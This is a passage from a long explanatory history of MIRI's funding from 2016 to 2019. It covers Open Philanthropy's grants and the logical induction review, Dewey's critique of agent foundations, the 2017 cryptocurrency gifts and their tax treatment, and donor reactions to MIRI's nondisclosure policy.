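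### The conditions for renewal

Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance that it would renew the grant after one year, partly to help MIRI plan ahead. It thought most of its questions would take longer to answer, and expected to carry out a more thorough reassessment after two years. To keep the money after that, MIRI would probably need to offer at least one of the following:

- a stronger case for the relevance of agent foundations, in a form that was easier to evaluate
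- impressive results from the machine learning agenda
- some new benefit of another kind

MIRI could therefore have kept its funding without persuading Open Philanthropy that agent foundations was useful. The conditions gave MIRI some reason to work on machine learning and a stronger reason to explain itself better. Logical induction was its best hope of meeting the first condition. MIRI thought it more impressive than anything the outside reviewers had seen, but Open Philanthropy was waiting for a written version before judging it. In 2017, before the two years were up, Open Philanthropy replaced the grant with a much larger one, as its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records.

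## Open Philanthropy's $3.75 million grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a second general support grant for MIRI, worth $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 grant. Nick Beckstead again led the investigation. Open Philanthropy said it had renewed and increased MIRI's funding sooner than it expected, and gave two main reasons.

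### One favourable review

The first reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. Open Philanthropy said the reviewer was interested in AI safety, and that at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community in general considered the reviewer outstanding. It had not previously found anyone who fitted this description so well and was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

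The reviewer's qualifications answered two obvious objections. MIRI had warned in 2016 that reviewers unfamiliar with its aims were unlikely to be impressed, but this reviewer already cared about the problem. Praise from a friend of MIRI with no standing in machine learning would also have persuaded few sceptics.

This was only one review, and Open Philanthropy did not say how many other researchers it had asked. If even a worthless theory would excite one outstanding researcher in ten, a funder who asked ten of them would have a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally offer any lab a comparable grant on the basis of one such review alone. It gave this review so much weight because it already thought well of MIRI's staff, their values and their long history with the subject.

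The second reason was that a large grant no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. Open Philanthropy had made few AI grants by 2016, so a big one to MIRI would have stood out, but it had since made several more. In *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), Richard Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, compares MIRI's $3.75 million with $30 million for OpenAI and almost $10 million for university groups.

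This second reason was unrelated to the quality of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had also thought in 2016 that it could make a case for any sum up to $1.5 million a year. The new grant was within that range, so Open Philanthropy could give much more than before with little change in its views.

### What the reviewer was judging

Logical induction treats a program's probabilities as market prices, which are acceptable only if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in his blog post *Stuff That's Happened* as a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

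*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) sketches a proof that the price of every statement must eventually settle. The argument is roughly that if the price of an unproved statement swung between 30 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 60, never having more than 30 cents at stake. The trader's profits would have no limit, so acceptable prices cannot behave this way.

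Philosophers had long used a stricter test of rational belief. A person passes only if their odds never allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. A bookmaker who knows a theorem the person hasn't worked out can always construct such a set, so only someone who already knew all of mathematics could pass. Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the test enough for a computer program to pass it.

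Garrabrant and colleagues also collected twelve properties that a good reasoner about mathematics should have. One was that a reasoner working on a hard problem should expect its later opinions to be more accurate than its present ones. This is close to the problem of trusting a more capable successor. They designed their method so that a computer can run it and efficient traders cannot exploit it, which are just two of the twelve properties. They proved that the other ten followed.

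A reviewer could admire this result without believing that it would make any AI safer. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm could not decide which questions were worth thinking about. The review mainly helped with one of Open Philanthropy's two problems in 2016, which was judging whether MIRI's work was technically good. It helped less in judging whether the work was relevant to safety.

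### Giving while sceptical

Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, because most of its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still supported scepticism. But the review had strengthened the narrower claim that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". Open Philanthropy said this judgement took into account how different the research was from other AI safety work.

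A funder can consistently believe both things. Suppose a grant to an ordinary safety project has a 50% chance of doing one unit of good, and the same money given to MIRI has a 5% chance of doing 20 units. The expected values are

ordinary project: 0.50 × 1 = 0.5

MIRI: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0.

The funder expects the MIRI grant to achieve nothing 19 times out of 20, but the grant is still the better choice. If MIRI's chance of success were only 1%, the grant's expected value would fall to 0.2 and the ordinary project would be better. The two are equal at 2.5%. A good review can therefore matter a lot if it makes a funder confident that the chance is above that threshold, even if the funder still thinks failure is much more likely.

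These numbers are invented, and Open Philanthropy published none of its own. The result depends heavily on the 20 units, and a funder could justify almost anything by making that figure large enough, as in Pascal's mugging. A large figure is more plausible here because MIRI's approach was unusual. If the more popular approaches all relied on the same mistaken assumption, they could all fail together, and research that did not rely on it would be worth much more. Viktoriya Krakovna, who writes about AI safety, made a similar case for MIRI that August. The Less Wrong discussion *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes a passage saying that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions "that other groups are not exploring".

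The change of opinion also meant that Gregory Lewis lost a $1,000 even-odds bet to Carl Shulman. The loser had to give the money to a charity of the winner's choice, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI must be doing better than he had supposed.

Shulman needed only for a very low opinion of MIRI to improve, and it did. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers might still have agreed with Lewis's original complaint that MIRI's results did not justify its budget.

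### Daniel Dewey's doubts

In July 2017, three months before the grant, Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey published *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, the fullest statement of a funder's doubts about agent foundations. He gave his own views and warned that some were very likely wrong, though he didn't know which.

Dewey began with the best version of MIRI's argument that he could write after more than 100 hours of work at Open Philanthropy. In this version, advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is capable enough. If its designers have no satisfying description of how it should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. They should therefore understand reasoning properly before they build advanced AI. Dewey compared this research to basic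 science, which had often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted.

Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings they could not describe. But he doubted that MIRI's theories would help them describe it. He had found no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to fix or design a real AI system. AIXI, the best-known theory of an ideal agent, had at most inspired a couple of accomplished researchers. If such theories were going to help with advanced AI, he expected at least some to help with current systems.

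He also thought a very promising theory would have won more strong supporters among AI researchers. Because of these two doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that MIRI's theories, if fully developed, would significantly help people build safe AI. He was assuming that others did relatively little safety research.

Dewey's credence fell to about 10% once he allowed for other approaches. He favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people had demonstrated or approved of, an approach based largely on Paul Christiano's ideas. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. It would not need to understand human values perfectly, because even a vague understanding would include the fact that people do not want to be killed. It could also learn to check with people when it was unsure. He admitted that this argument was loose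 and that little work had been done on the approach.

He took one objection to his second doubt particularly seriously. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. Their silence seemed to him to result from MIRI's isolation and way of writing, which might also explain the silence of AI researchers. He rejected the comparison because a few philosophers who had seriously examined the decision theory thought highly of it, and he knew of no equivalent evidence for MIRI's work on AI. The anonymous review provided such evidence, but it did much less to answer his first doubt, about whether the theories would apply to real systems.

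Dewey still wanted Open Philanthropy to fund some of the research. Other funders were likely to neglect it, and he understood that MIRI could expand with more money alone, whereas other safety projects also needed a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time. But he expected most of the value of its AI safety grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and its dangers, and MIRI's mathematics attracted few of them. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about helping it grow.

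The October grant helped MIRI grow. Open Philanthropy did not explain why it had moved beyond Dewey's position, but the review is the most likely reason. Dewey had written that he wasn't sure how many strong supporters it would take to change his mind. That winter, he and Beckstead both recommended MIRI to individual donors, according to MIRI (2018).

### The replies to Dewey

Nate Soares called Dewey's summary of MIRI's case decent, but thought it made MIRI sound too worried about trivial errors. His concern was early choices that seem small but are hard to undo. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and this was still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares did not expect an AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe, and thought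 a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working.

He also explained why MIRI studied uncertainty about mathematics even though it had no particular disaster in mind. Any system that reasons realistically about the world will face such uncertainty, so people who want to direct its reasoning need to understand how it handles it. He thought a good theory could be useful the way probability theory already was in machine learning. This was a reasonable hope, but Dewey had asked for examples of complete theories of reasoning improving real systems, and probability theory is a much more general tool.

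Wei Dai questioned the comparison with Christiano's approach, suggesting that it might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. Dai was right that it was early to rely on Christiano's approach, and Dewey agreed that the point had some merit.

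Dai also noticed that all four advisers on the 2016 grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly critical advisers about its grant to OpenAI, where two of the four worked. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the other two, defended the OpenAI grant but agreed that the published account of it did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. He also pointed out that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew it better.

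Nine years later, Ngo made the harsher criticism that Dewey had let people who did not yet take the dangers of AI seriously decide which research deserved money. This is a fair objection to Dewey's point about attracting newcomers, which did depend on what AI researchers already liked, but it is less fair to the rest of the essay. Dewey relied most on Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who did take the dangers seriously, and he argued separately that MIRI's theories would not fit real systems.

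That argument has held up fairly well. Ngo acknowledges that developers have come much closer to human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, but he replies that a correct forecast of how people would build AI does not show which safety research was worth funding. Dewey would probably have accepted this in part, since his case also depended on the alternatives being good. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still counted MIRI's approach among the most controversial in the field.

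Dai also objected to Ngo's account, arguing that more money in 2016 would have paid for a small team at MIRI to try to build a self-improving AI. When Ngo asked for evidence, Dai gave weak support for this claim, citing a plan from about 2013 that MIRI had not clearly retracted and a former employee's recollections.

### The half-of-budget rule

Open Philanthropy aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget. It had written in March 2017 that it typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding, because depending too heavily on one funder would make the organisation "fragile". The limit also helped charities stay independent, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*. Holden Karnofsky later described the limit as a source of nervousness more than a fixed rule.

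MIRI had given Open Philanthropy a conservative estimate of what it could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020. The grant covered half of this, so the estimate must have been about $2.5 million a year. The increase was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy was also willing to give more if MIRI could use the money well and outside donations kept pace.

The rule made other donors more important. If they had given MIRI only $1 million in a year, Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million would have been 56% of the total. If Open Philanthropy had then cut its gift to match theirs, MIRI would have lost another $250,000. Each dollar by which other donors fell short of $1.25 million would therefore have cost MIRI two dollars. Open Philanthropy did not say that it would apply the rule this strictly, but MIRI had a good reason to keep its smaller donors.

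The first $1.25 million arrived that October and was the largest payment MIRI had ever received, ahead of a cryptocurrency gift in May, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). It equalled about two-thirds of what MIRI expected to spend in 2017.

In December, MIRI (2017) announced that it hoped to hire around ten research staff over the next two years. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019, up from roughly $1.9 million. It had previously planned to grow slowly to $3–4 million a year and then stop at 13 to 17 researchers, but it now expected to pass that level. Even with Open Philanthropy's next instalment, this growth would have left it with only about nine months of runway at the start of 2019, so it asked other donors for enough to extend that to eighteen.

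Most of the new staff would be software engineers. MIRI wanted to explore new lines of research alongside agent foundations, and it thought good engineers would be easier to find than mathematicians who could work independently. Its first two engineering hires were Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, from a search startup. A theorem about ideal reasoning had helped win the grant, but the money was general support, so MIRI could spend part of it on programmers to test other ideas. Open Philanthropy knew this and listed research engineers among the people whose salaries it expected to pay.

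Hiring again went more slowly than MIRI had hoped, and a year later it had added two research staff towards its goal of ten. Its spending still rose faster than planned, to $3.66 million in 2018, and Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million covered about a third of that.

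## The cryptocurrency gifts of 2017

People who had made money in cryptocurrency gave MIRI about $2.5 million in 2017, twice what Open Philanthropy paid it that year. The first gift, worth $1.01 million, came on 30 May from an anonymous investor in Ethereum. It was a surprise, and MIRI's largest donation up to then, according to MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). Most of the rest came in December, during a campaign that raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors. The largest cryptocurrency gifts that MIRI announced were these:

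| Month | Donor | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May | Anonymous Ethereum investor | $1.01 million |
| December | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $763,970 |
| December | Christian Calderon, a cryptocurrency enthusiast | $367,575 |
| December | Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, as a match | $300,000 |
| December | Marius van Voorden, an early Bitcoin investor | $59,251 |

MIRI reported that 66% of the December total, or about $1.65 million, was in cryptocurrency. The May gift brings this to about $2.66 million. In its review of 2017, written in late 2018, MIRI put cryptocurrency at about 42% of the $5,849,500 it raised that year, or $2.46 million. The five gifts in the table add up to slightly more than that, so the review's percentage looks a little low. By either figure, cryptocurrency brought in about twice as much as Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million.

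A few people accounted for most of the December money. By the middle of the month MIRI had received $697,638 from 137 donors, more than half of it from Calderon. But the campaign also did well among ordinary supporters. Forty-two donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 contributed a total of $631,595, almost exactly what the record campaign of summer 2015 had raised from all its donors.

MIRI described Smith and the Crowleys as professional poker players. Card Player, a poker magazine, says the Crowley brothers made their living at daily fantasy sports and calls them effective altruists. The three men offered to match gifts to ten charities, listed in MIRI's *End-of-the-year matching challenge!* (2017). Most of the ten worked on global health, animal welfare or bail for poor defendants, and MIRI was the only one concerned with global catastrophes. MIRI's donors reached the $300,000 matching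 limit within two weeks. They gave about $2.2 million that month, so the three men would almost certainly have paid the full match whatever any one small donor did.

### Why a price boom produces gifts

Bitcoin rose from $1,000 in January 2017 to nearly $20,000 by the end of the year, as Roberts (2018) reported in *Bitcoin Charity Donations Soared 10-Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says*. The rise made holders much richer. It also increased the value of each coin they gave, from about $2,500 in June to $17,900 on 15 December, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Cryptocurrency Philanthropy Rises Sharply* (2018).

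American tax law gave cryptocurrency holders another reason to donate. The IRS treats cryptocurrency as property, so a person who sells it at a profit owes tax on the gain. Donating it to a charity avoids that tax, and a donor who has held it for more than a year can generally deduct its full market value from taxable income.

Suppose someone bought coins for $5,000 several years ago and they are now worth $100,000. Suppose also that this person pays 20% tax on long-term gains and 40% on other income. Selling the coins would leave

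$100,000 − 0.20 × ($100,000 − $5,000) = $81,000.

A donor who gives the coins away forgoes that $81,000 but saves $40,000 in income tax through the deduction, so the $100,000 gift costs the donor $41,000. Giving $100,000 in cash would cost the same donor $60,000. The more the coins have risen in value, the larger the tax on selling them and the less it costs to donate them instead.

The tax rules favoured people who had bought early. Someone who bought a bitcoin for $1,000 in January and gave it away in December could deduct only the $1,000. Donors could also generally deduct no more than 30% of their adjusted gross income for the year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fidelity Charitable Now Accepts Bitcoin Donations* (2015). Deducting $100,000 in a single year would require an income of at least $333,000.

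Taxes explain the timing and form of the gifts better than they explain why people gave, since the donor in the example still ends up $41,000 poorer. American tax law also may not have influenced the largest gift of the year, made in May, because MIRI counted it as coming from abroad.

Other charities also received large gifts of cryptocurrency. Fidelity Charitable, which runs donor-advised funds, took in $69 million in cryptocurrency in 2017, up from $7million the year before. The money came from 169 donors, who gave an average of about $408,000 each. Fidelity Charitable's *2018 Giving Report* (2018) notes a surge at the end of the year, when the price of Bitcoin peaked.

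Giving responds to share prices in a similar way. *Charitable donations are more responsive to stock market booms than busts* (List and Peysakhovich, 2011) compared American share prices with individual giving from 1968 to 2007 and found that giving responded more to rises than to falls. Cryptocurrency gifts have been less steady. Fidelity Charitable's donors gave $786 million in cryptocurrency in 2024 (Fidelity, *2025 Giving Report*, 2025) and $326 million in 2025 (Fidelity Charitable, *2026 Giving Report*, 2026).

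MIRI was well placed to benefit because it already had supporters in cryptocurrency. Jed McCaleb's gift of XRP had made up a third of its contributions in 2013.

### The three targets and the hiring plan

MIRI set the December campaign's targets by working out how fast it could hire the ten or so research staff it wanted and still enter 2019 with eighteen months of runway. It assumed the campaign would bring in a third of all donations between then and the start of 2019, excluding Open Philanthropy's grant and any large unexpected gifts, so each target implied total donations three times as large.

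| Target | Implied donations by early 2019 | What MIRI could do |
|---|---|---|
| $625,000 | $1.88 million | Hire as planned in 2018, then probably slow down or stop |
| $850,000 | $2.55 million | Carry out the whole plan, roughly doubling the research staff over 2018 and 2019 |
| $1.25 million | $3.75 million | Hire about twice as fast, or offer higher salaries |

The campaign raised twice its top target. The middle target was based on an assumption about how much MIRI would receive over thirteen months, and MIRI received nearly that much in one month.

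Subtracting the 66% given in cryptocurrency leaves about $850,000, which was the middle target. By MIRI's own estimates, it could therefore have carried out its hiring plan without December's cryptocurrency, although its reserves already included the May gift when it made those estimates. The comparison is rough, since some of these donors might otherwise have given dollars, but it suggests that the December gifts mainly gave MIRI a larger margin of safety and the option of hiring faster.

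The windfall also made MIRI less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which aimed to support only about half of its budget. Other donors gave $4.6 million in 2017, more than twice what MIRI spent that year.

MIRI had left surprise gifts out of its targets because it thought it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". This was sensible, since a researcher needs a salary every year and another boom may not come for several. By early 2018 the price of Bitcoin had fallen below $6,000, a third of its mid-December level. MIRI told long-standing supporters that its much stronger reserves might make this a better year than usual to consider giving to other projects, though it knew of none where it thought extra money would do more good.

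### What the money paid for

Very little of the cryptocurrency money paid for work done in 2017. MIRI spent about $2.1 million that year and raised $5.85 million, so it added about $3.75 million to its reserves, slightly more than it spent in 2018. Without any cryptocurrency, it would still have raised about $3.4 million. The gifts went into the same account as MIRI's other money, so no one can trace them to particular salaries.

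The review of 2017 shows that, as the money came in, MIRI had begun projects that relied much more on programming and experiment and was changing how it recruited to reach engineers. Several candidates spent the summer training as research engineers, and MIRI hired one of them. Blake Borgeson, a former chief technology officer of a biotechnology company who later joined MIRI's board, helped with recruitment.

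*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described the new work. Developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, making a very large number of small adjustments that each slightly improve the system's performance. The result may work well without anyone understanding how. MIRI wanted a different basis for building capable systems that would, from the start, let people see how a system reasoned. Its staff wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

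Soares said good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to this work, whereas MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician. If he was right, the change eased the shortage of candidates that had held MIRI back until 2015. He acknowledged that most outsiders would probably still see no practical interest in the new research.

MIRI also continued its agent foundations research. Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Marcello Herreshoff had joined the research staff by July 2017, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Benson-Tilsen had worked on logical induction, and Demski went on to write *Embedded Agency* with Scott Garrabrant. MIRI had hired Eisenstat and Herreshoff before the May gift arrived, so the gift can't have been the reason for those two hires.

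MIRI also scored its published research each year from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). For 2017 it gave itself a 3 in decision theory, the same as the year before. It had forecast a 1 for work on how an agent can trust a successor, but gave itself a 4. Its score for work on how an agent can model a world larger than itself fell from 5 to 2, as it had predicted. Although MIRI assigned these scores itself, they don't suggest that engineering had displaced the mathematical research.

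Only the machine learning programme shrank. MIRI had announced it in 2016, and Open Philanthropy had thought it might be more useful than agent foundations. MIRI found the programme's problems harder to make progress on than those in its other programmes, and the researchers working on them left for other projects. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than it had budgeted.

Hiring picked up slowly. In 2018 MIRI recruited two software engineers, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun, and ran workshops for engineers with the Center for Applied Rationality, one of which Weinstein-Raun had attended, according to MIRI (2018). That year's summer fellows programme had more than 170 applicants for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places in 2017. Interns worked mainly on how an agent can approve successors like itself. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since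 the December campaign, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer, and lowered the forecast to six to eight by the end of 2019. MIRI reached eight. It had more than enough money for ten, so its difficulty was again finding people.

### Whether the donors chose the direction

MIRI announced its change of direction in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), published on 30 April, a month before the first of these gifts arrived. It planned to spend the year exploring some new research directions, mostly in private, and was hiring software engineers to test ideas quickly. It said it was doing this because senior staff now expected human-level AI sooner, partly due to successes like AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go.

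Soares traced the ideas to himself, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who had begun an early version of the work around 2015. In 2015, MIRI also told donors that it would start a second research team with a different approach if it raised $6 million. It never came close to that target, but Soares said that at least one of the new directions drew heavily on alternatives he had been considering then.

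Money did affect the scale of the new research. In April MIRI expected to spend $2.1–2.5 million in 2017 and gave no figure for how many engineers it wanted. In December, after the May gift and Open Philanthropy's grant, it planned to add ten staff and increase its budget to $3.5 million in 2019. Soares wrote that MIRI's recent financial success allowed it to try new approaches while continuing the old one. The review said the money let MIRI go ahead with its plans "with a lot more confidence". With less money, MIRI would probably still have tried the new research but with fewer engineers, or had to choose between engineers and mathematicians.

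The December donors may have liked the plan, since MIRI said in its appeal that most of the new staff would be engineers, and anyone who disapproved could have given elsewhere. But the choice was MIRI's, and there is no sign that any donor asked for the change or attached conditions to a gift. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI quoted him in a later account of its strategy.

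### Donors who published no assessment

Open Philanthropy had explained at length why it doubted agent foundations, and it was still sceptical when it increased its support in October. The cryptocurrency donors published no assessment of the research. Their gifts alone don't show whether they had studied it carefully in private, trusted MIRI's staff, or simply thought the danger from AI was important.

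Other donors could therefore learn much less from these gifts than from Open Philanthropy's smaller one. Open Philanthropy's reviews contained criticisms that readers could check, as Soares did when he conceded that one proof had gaps, while the December results showed only that some people with valuable coins had chosen MIRI. Even the size of a gift revealed little about the donor's opinion, because it depended so much on the price that week.

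Ben Hoskin, Zvi Mowshowitz and Jacob Falkovich each recommended donating to MIRI in blog posts that winter, according to MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018). MIRI thought Falkovich's post had plausibly raised more than $27,000, including matching money. That was about 1% of the campaign's total, and none of the largest cryptocurrency donors is known to have relied on such a post.

Open Philanthropy formed a low opinion of MIRI's research in 2016, which cost MIRI up to $1 million a year. The May gift made up that sum for one year, and MIRI did not have to persuade any reviewers to get it. A charity with several donors who give without such a review can pursue an unpopular idea for longer, which is valuable if the idea is good. It also has less reason to explain the idea to people who doubt it, and by 2017 MIRI was already publishing less of its work.

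MIRI received more cryptocurrency gifts after 2017, though it could not have planned on them. In 2018 a second anonymous Ethereum investor gave $1.02 million through a fund for Canadian donors. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that Buterin and the donor of May 2017 both gave again in 2021. However, in its current list of top contributors, MIRI credits the anonymous 2021 gift to the investor from 2018.

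## Open Philanthropy's grants of 2019 and 2020, and fundraising for unpublished research

On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which it would keep most new results to itself unless it expected a specific safety benefit from releasing them. Four days later it opened a campaign for at least $500,000, asking donors to fund research that would mostly go unpublished.

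Soares gave several reasons for the policy. He thought a theory of how to build controllable AI might also help people build more powerful AI, much as probability theory had eventually helped them build programs that recognise images. He also thought nobody could reliably tell in advance which ideas would do this. MIRI's researchers had caught themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats. Finally, Soares believed outsiders got little from early work. He compared it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations.

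Soares admitted that the policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get comments on the work and raise money, since donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. He said MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it had become workable partly because MIRI was less short of money. The large gifts of 2017 had therefore made it easier for MIRI to stop showing its work to later donors.

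The secrecy mostly affected the newer, software-based research. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others kept publishing on agent foundations, though MIRI described several of their 2018 results as relatively small. But Soares also said he had solved the original version of a central problem in agent foundations, how an agent can approve successors like itself, and donors had to take his word for it until a paper appeared. He said the paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", and that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

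### The campaigns of 2018 and 2019

MIRI (2018) based its fundraising targets on the aim of raising enough each year to pay for the next. It had raised about $4.3 million by 25 November and expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019, most likely $4.8 million. The lower target would cover the most likely figure, and the higher target would cover the top of the range.

| Campaign | Target | Raised | Donors |
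|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $625,000 to $1.25 million | $2,504,625 | 358 |
| Late 2018 | $500,000 and $1.2 million | $951,817 | 348 |
| December 2019 | $1 million | $601,120 | over 259 |

In 2018, MIRI could still tell donors how it had used the previous year's surplus. It had run eight workshops for computer scientists, which produced one full-time researcher and about ten good candidates. It had also expanded its internships and raised the pay of staff who had once asked for low salaries to save it money. This was reasonable evidence that MIRI could use money to add staff, but donors could not tell whether the staff were discovering anything.

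According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), matching money made up about 37% of the 2018 total. The largest part, $229,000, came through a drive organised by the poker player Dan Smith. Donors' employers added more than $62,000. Facebook offered $7 million to match gifts to charities on one November morning. The money ran out within sixteen seconds, but eleven MIRI supporters had claimed $40,072 of it by then. Another scheme gave extra weight to the number of separate donors, and MIRI received more than 91% of its matching fund because 64 people had made qualifying gifts, compared with 22 for the runner-up.

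Cryptocurrency holders supplied about 6% of the money in 2018, down from 66% in 2017. Excluding their gifts, the campaign raised about $895,000 in 2018 and about $850,000 in 2017. These totals give no sign that secrecy put donors off, although they had only five weeks to consider it and matching gifts may have hidden a decline.

MIRI's next fundraiser missed its target by about $400,000. *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* listed eight possible causes and said MIRI did not know how much each had mattered. One was MIRI's secrecy about its research, because several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. Some holders of Ethereum were waiting for a better price. A change in American tax law had altered when and how much people gave, and some supporters who used to earn money to donate had taken jobs in the field instead.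 MIRI had also encouraged people to give sooner, which might have brought some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018. Another possible cause was chance, since a few large donors usually had a big effect on the total and nobody had given more than $100,000 this time.

Another cause on MIRI's list, the loss of matching money, accounts for most of the fall since 2018. About $352,000 of the 2018 total was matching money, so donors themselves gave roughly $600,000. In 2019 Facebook matched $45,915 and employers added a sum that MIRI did not publish, so donors themselves gave at most $555,000. Their own gifts fell by at least $45,000, while the total fell by $351,000. Even the smaller fall need not be due to secrecy, because some people may have given less when less matching was on offer. However, both campaigns came after the policy, and MIRI might have raised more in each without it.

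In MIRI's 2019 appeal, Soares gave donors a further reason to hesitate when he wrote that progress had been slower than expected and that he had hoped for more exciting results by then. He still felt a little less confused each week. He gave the example of researchers realising that three apparently unrelated problems all called for order theory, the mathematics of how things can be ranked. He expected better results reasonably soon. His candour was to his credit, but donors had no way to check whether he was really becoming less confused.

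### Larks stops giving

The writer Larks publishes a yearly review of AI safety charities that compares each one's output with its budget. Larks had been a summer fellow at MIRI and had donated to it for many years, but stopped in December 2018. Larks wrote the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. Larks could not in good faith give to MIRI without more disclosure, and added that MIRI already had large reserves and one of the biggest budgets in the field. Larks donated instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

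Larks accepted that some safety research might be too dangerous to publish, and doubted that anyone was much better placed to do it than MIRI. If donors refused to fund secret work, researchers would be tempted to publish dangerous ideas to get money, but donors who paid anyone claiming their work was too important to reveal would sooner or later pay a charlatan. Even honest researchers might have found nothing worth publishing, or might simply enjoy believing that they had important secrets. Larks added that many talented, reclusive teams in the past had spent years on something pointless.

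One solution would be to fund only people whose morals were beyond question, but Larks did not think MIRI or many other organisations met that standard. Another would be for large donors to read the secret work and vouch for it. Larks said that if MIRI was doing this, it had not said so publicly.

A year later Larks still held much the same view, but praised some of what MIRI did publish. Larks called *Risks from Learned Optimization* excellent. It was a 2019 paper on how a trained system might acquire goals of its own. Larks also noted, at MIRI's suggestion, that a leading philosophy journal had accepted *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on MIRI's decision theory. Other donors and philosophers could therefore still judge part of agent foundations from published work.

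One reader replied that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was public, and that Paul Christiano and Wei Dai had engaged with it mostly to say they didn't see why it would succeed. Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had checked it and had given MIRI a substantial sum because it liked the logical induction paper. The first reader agreed but recalled that an earlier check had gone badly, and for this reason hoped MIRI would keep writing up a few clear results. Outside scrutiny had been rare, but the one clearly favourable review had brought MIRI millions of dollars, and that review would have been impossible if MIRI had kept the result secret.

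A researcher funded by MIRI suggested that donors judge a charity by its public output and treat private work as a kind of overhead. This rule is easy to apply, but it would make MIRI look more expensive the more it spent on private work, however good that work was.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's case for trust

The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and gives them to recipients chosen by experts, kept giving to MIRI. Its largest grant to MIRI came in August 2018, before the new policy. Nick Beckstead, who had led both of Open Philanthropy's investigations of MIRI, recommended $488,994 as he was leaving his role as the fund's manager, according to EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018). The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2018* (2018) says he wanted five organisations to find ways of using money to save their staff time, and was not choosing them for any particular research. He set the sums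 roughly by number of staff, with extra for MIRI because the fund's donors were more interested in it. That November, MIRI was one of four recipients that shared $95,500, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018).

Oliver Habryka made the fullest argument for trusting MIRI when he explained a much smaller grant, of $50,000, in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019). He hoped MIRI would produce a basic theory of intelligent agents comparable to the work of Alan Turing or Claude Shannon. He had been pessimistic about MIRI's methods, but logical induction surprised him. He did not know whether it would lead anywhere, but he now thought the methods could at least make progress.

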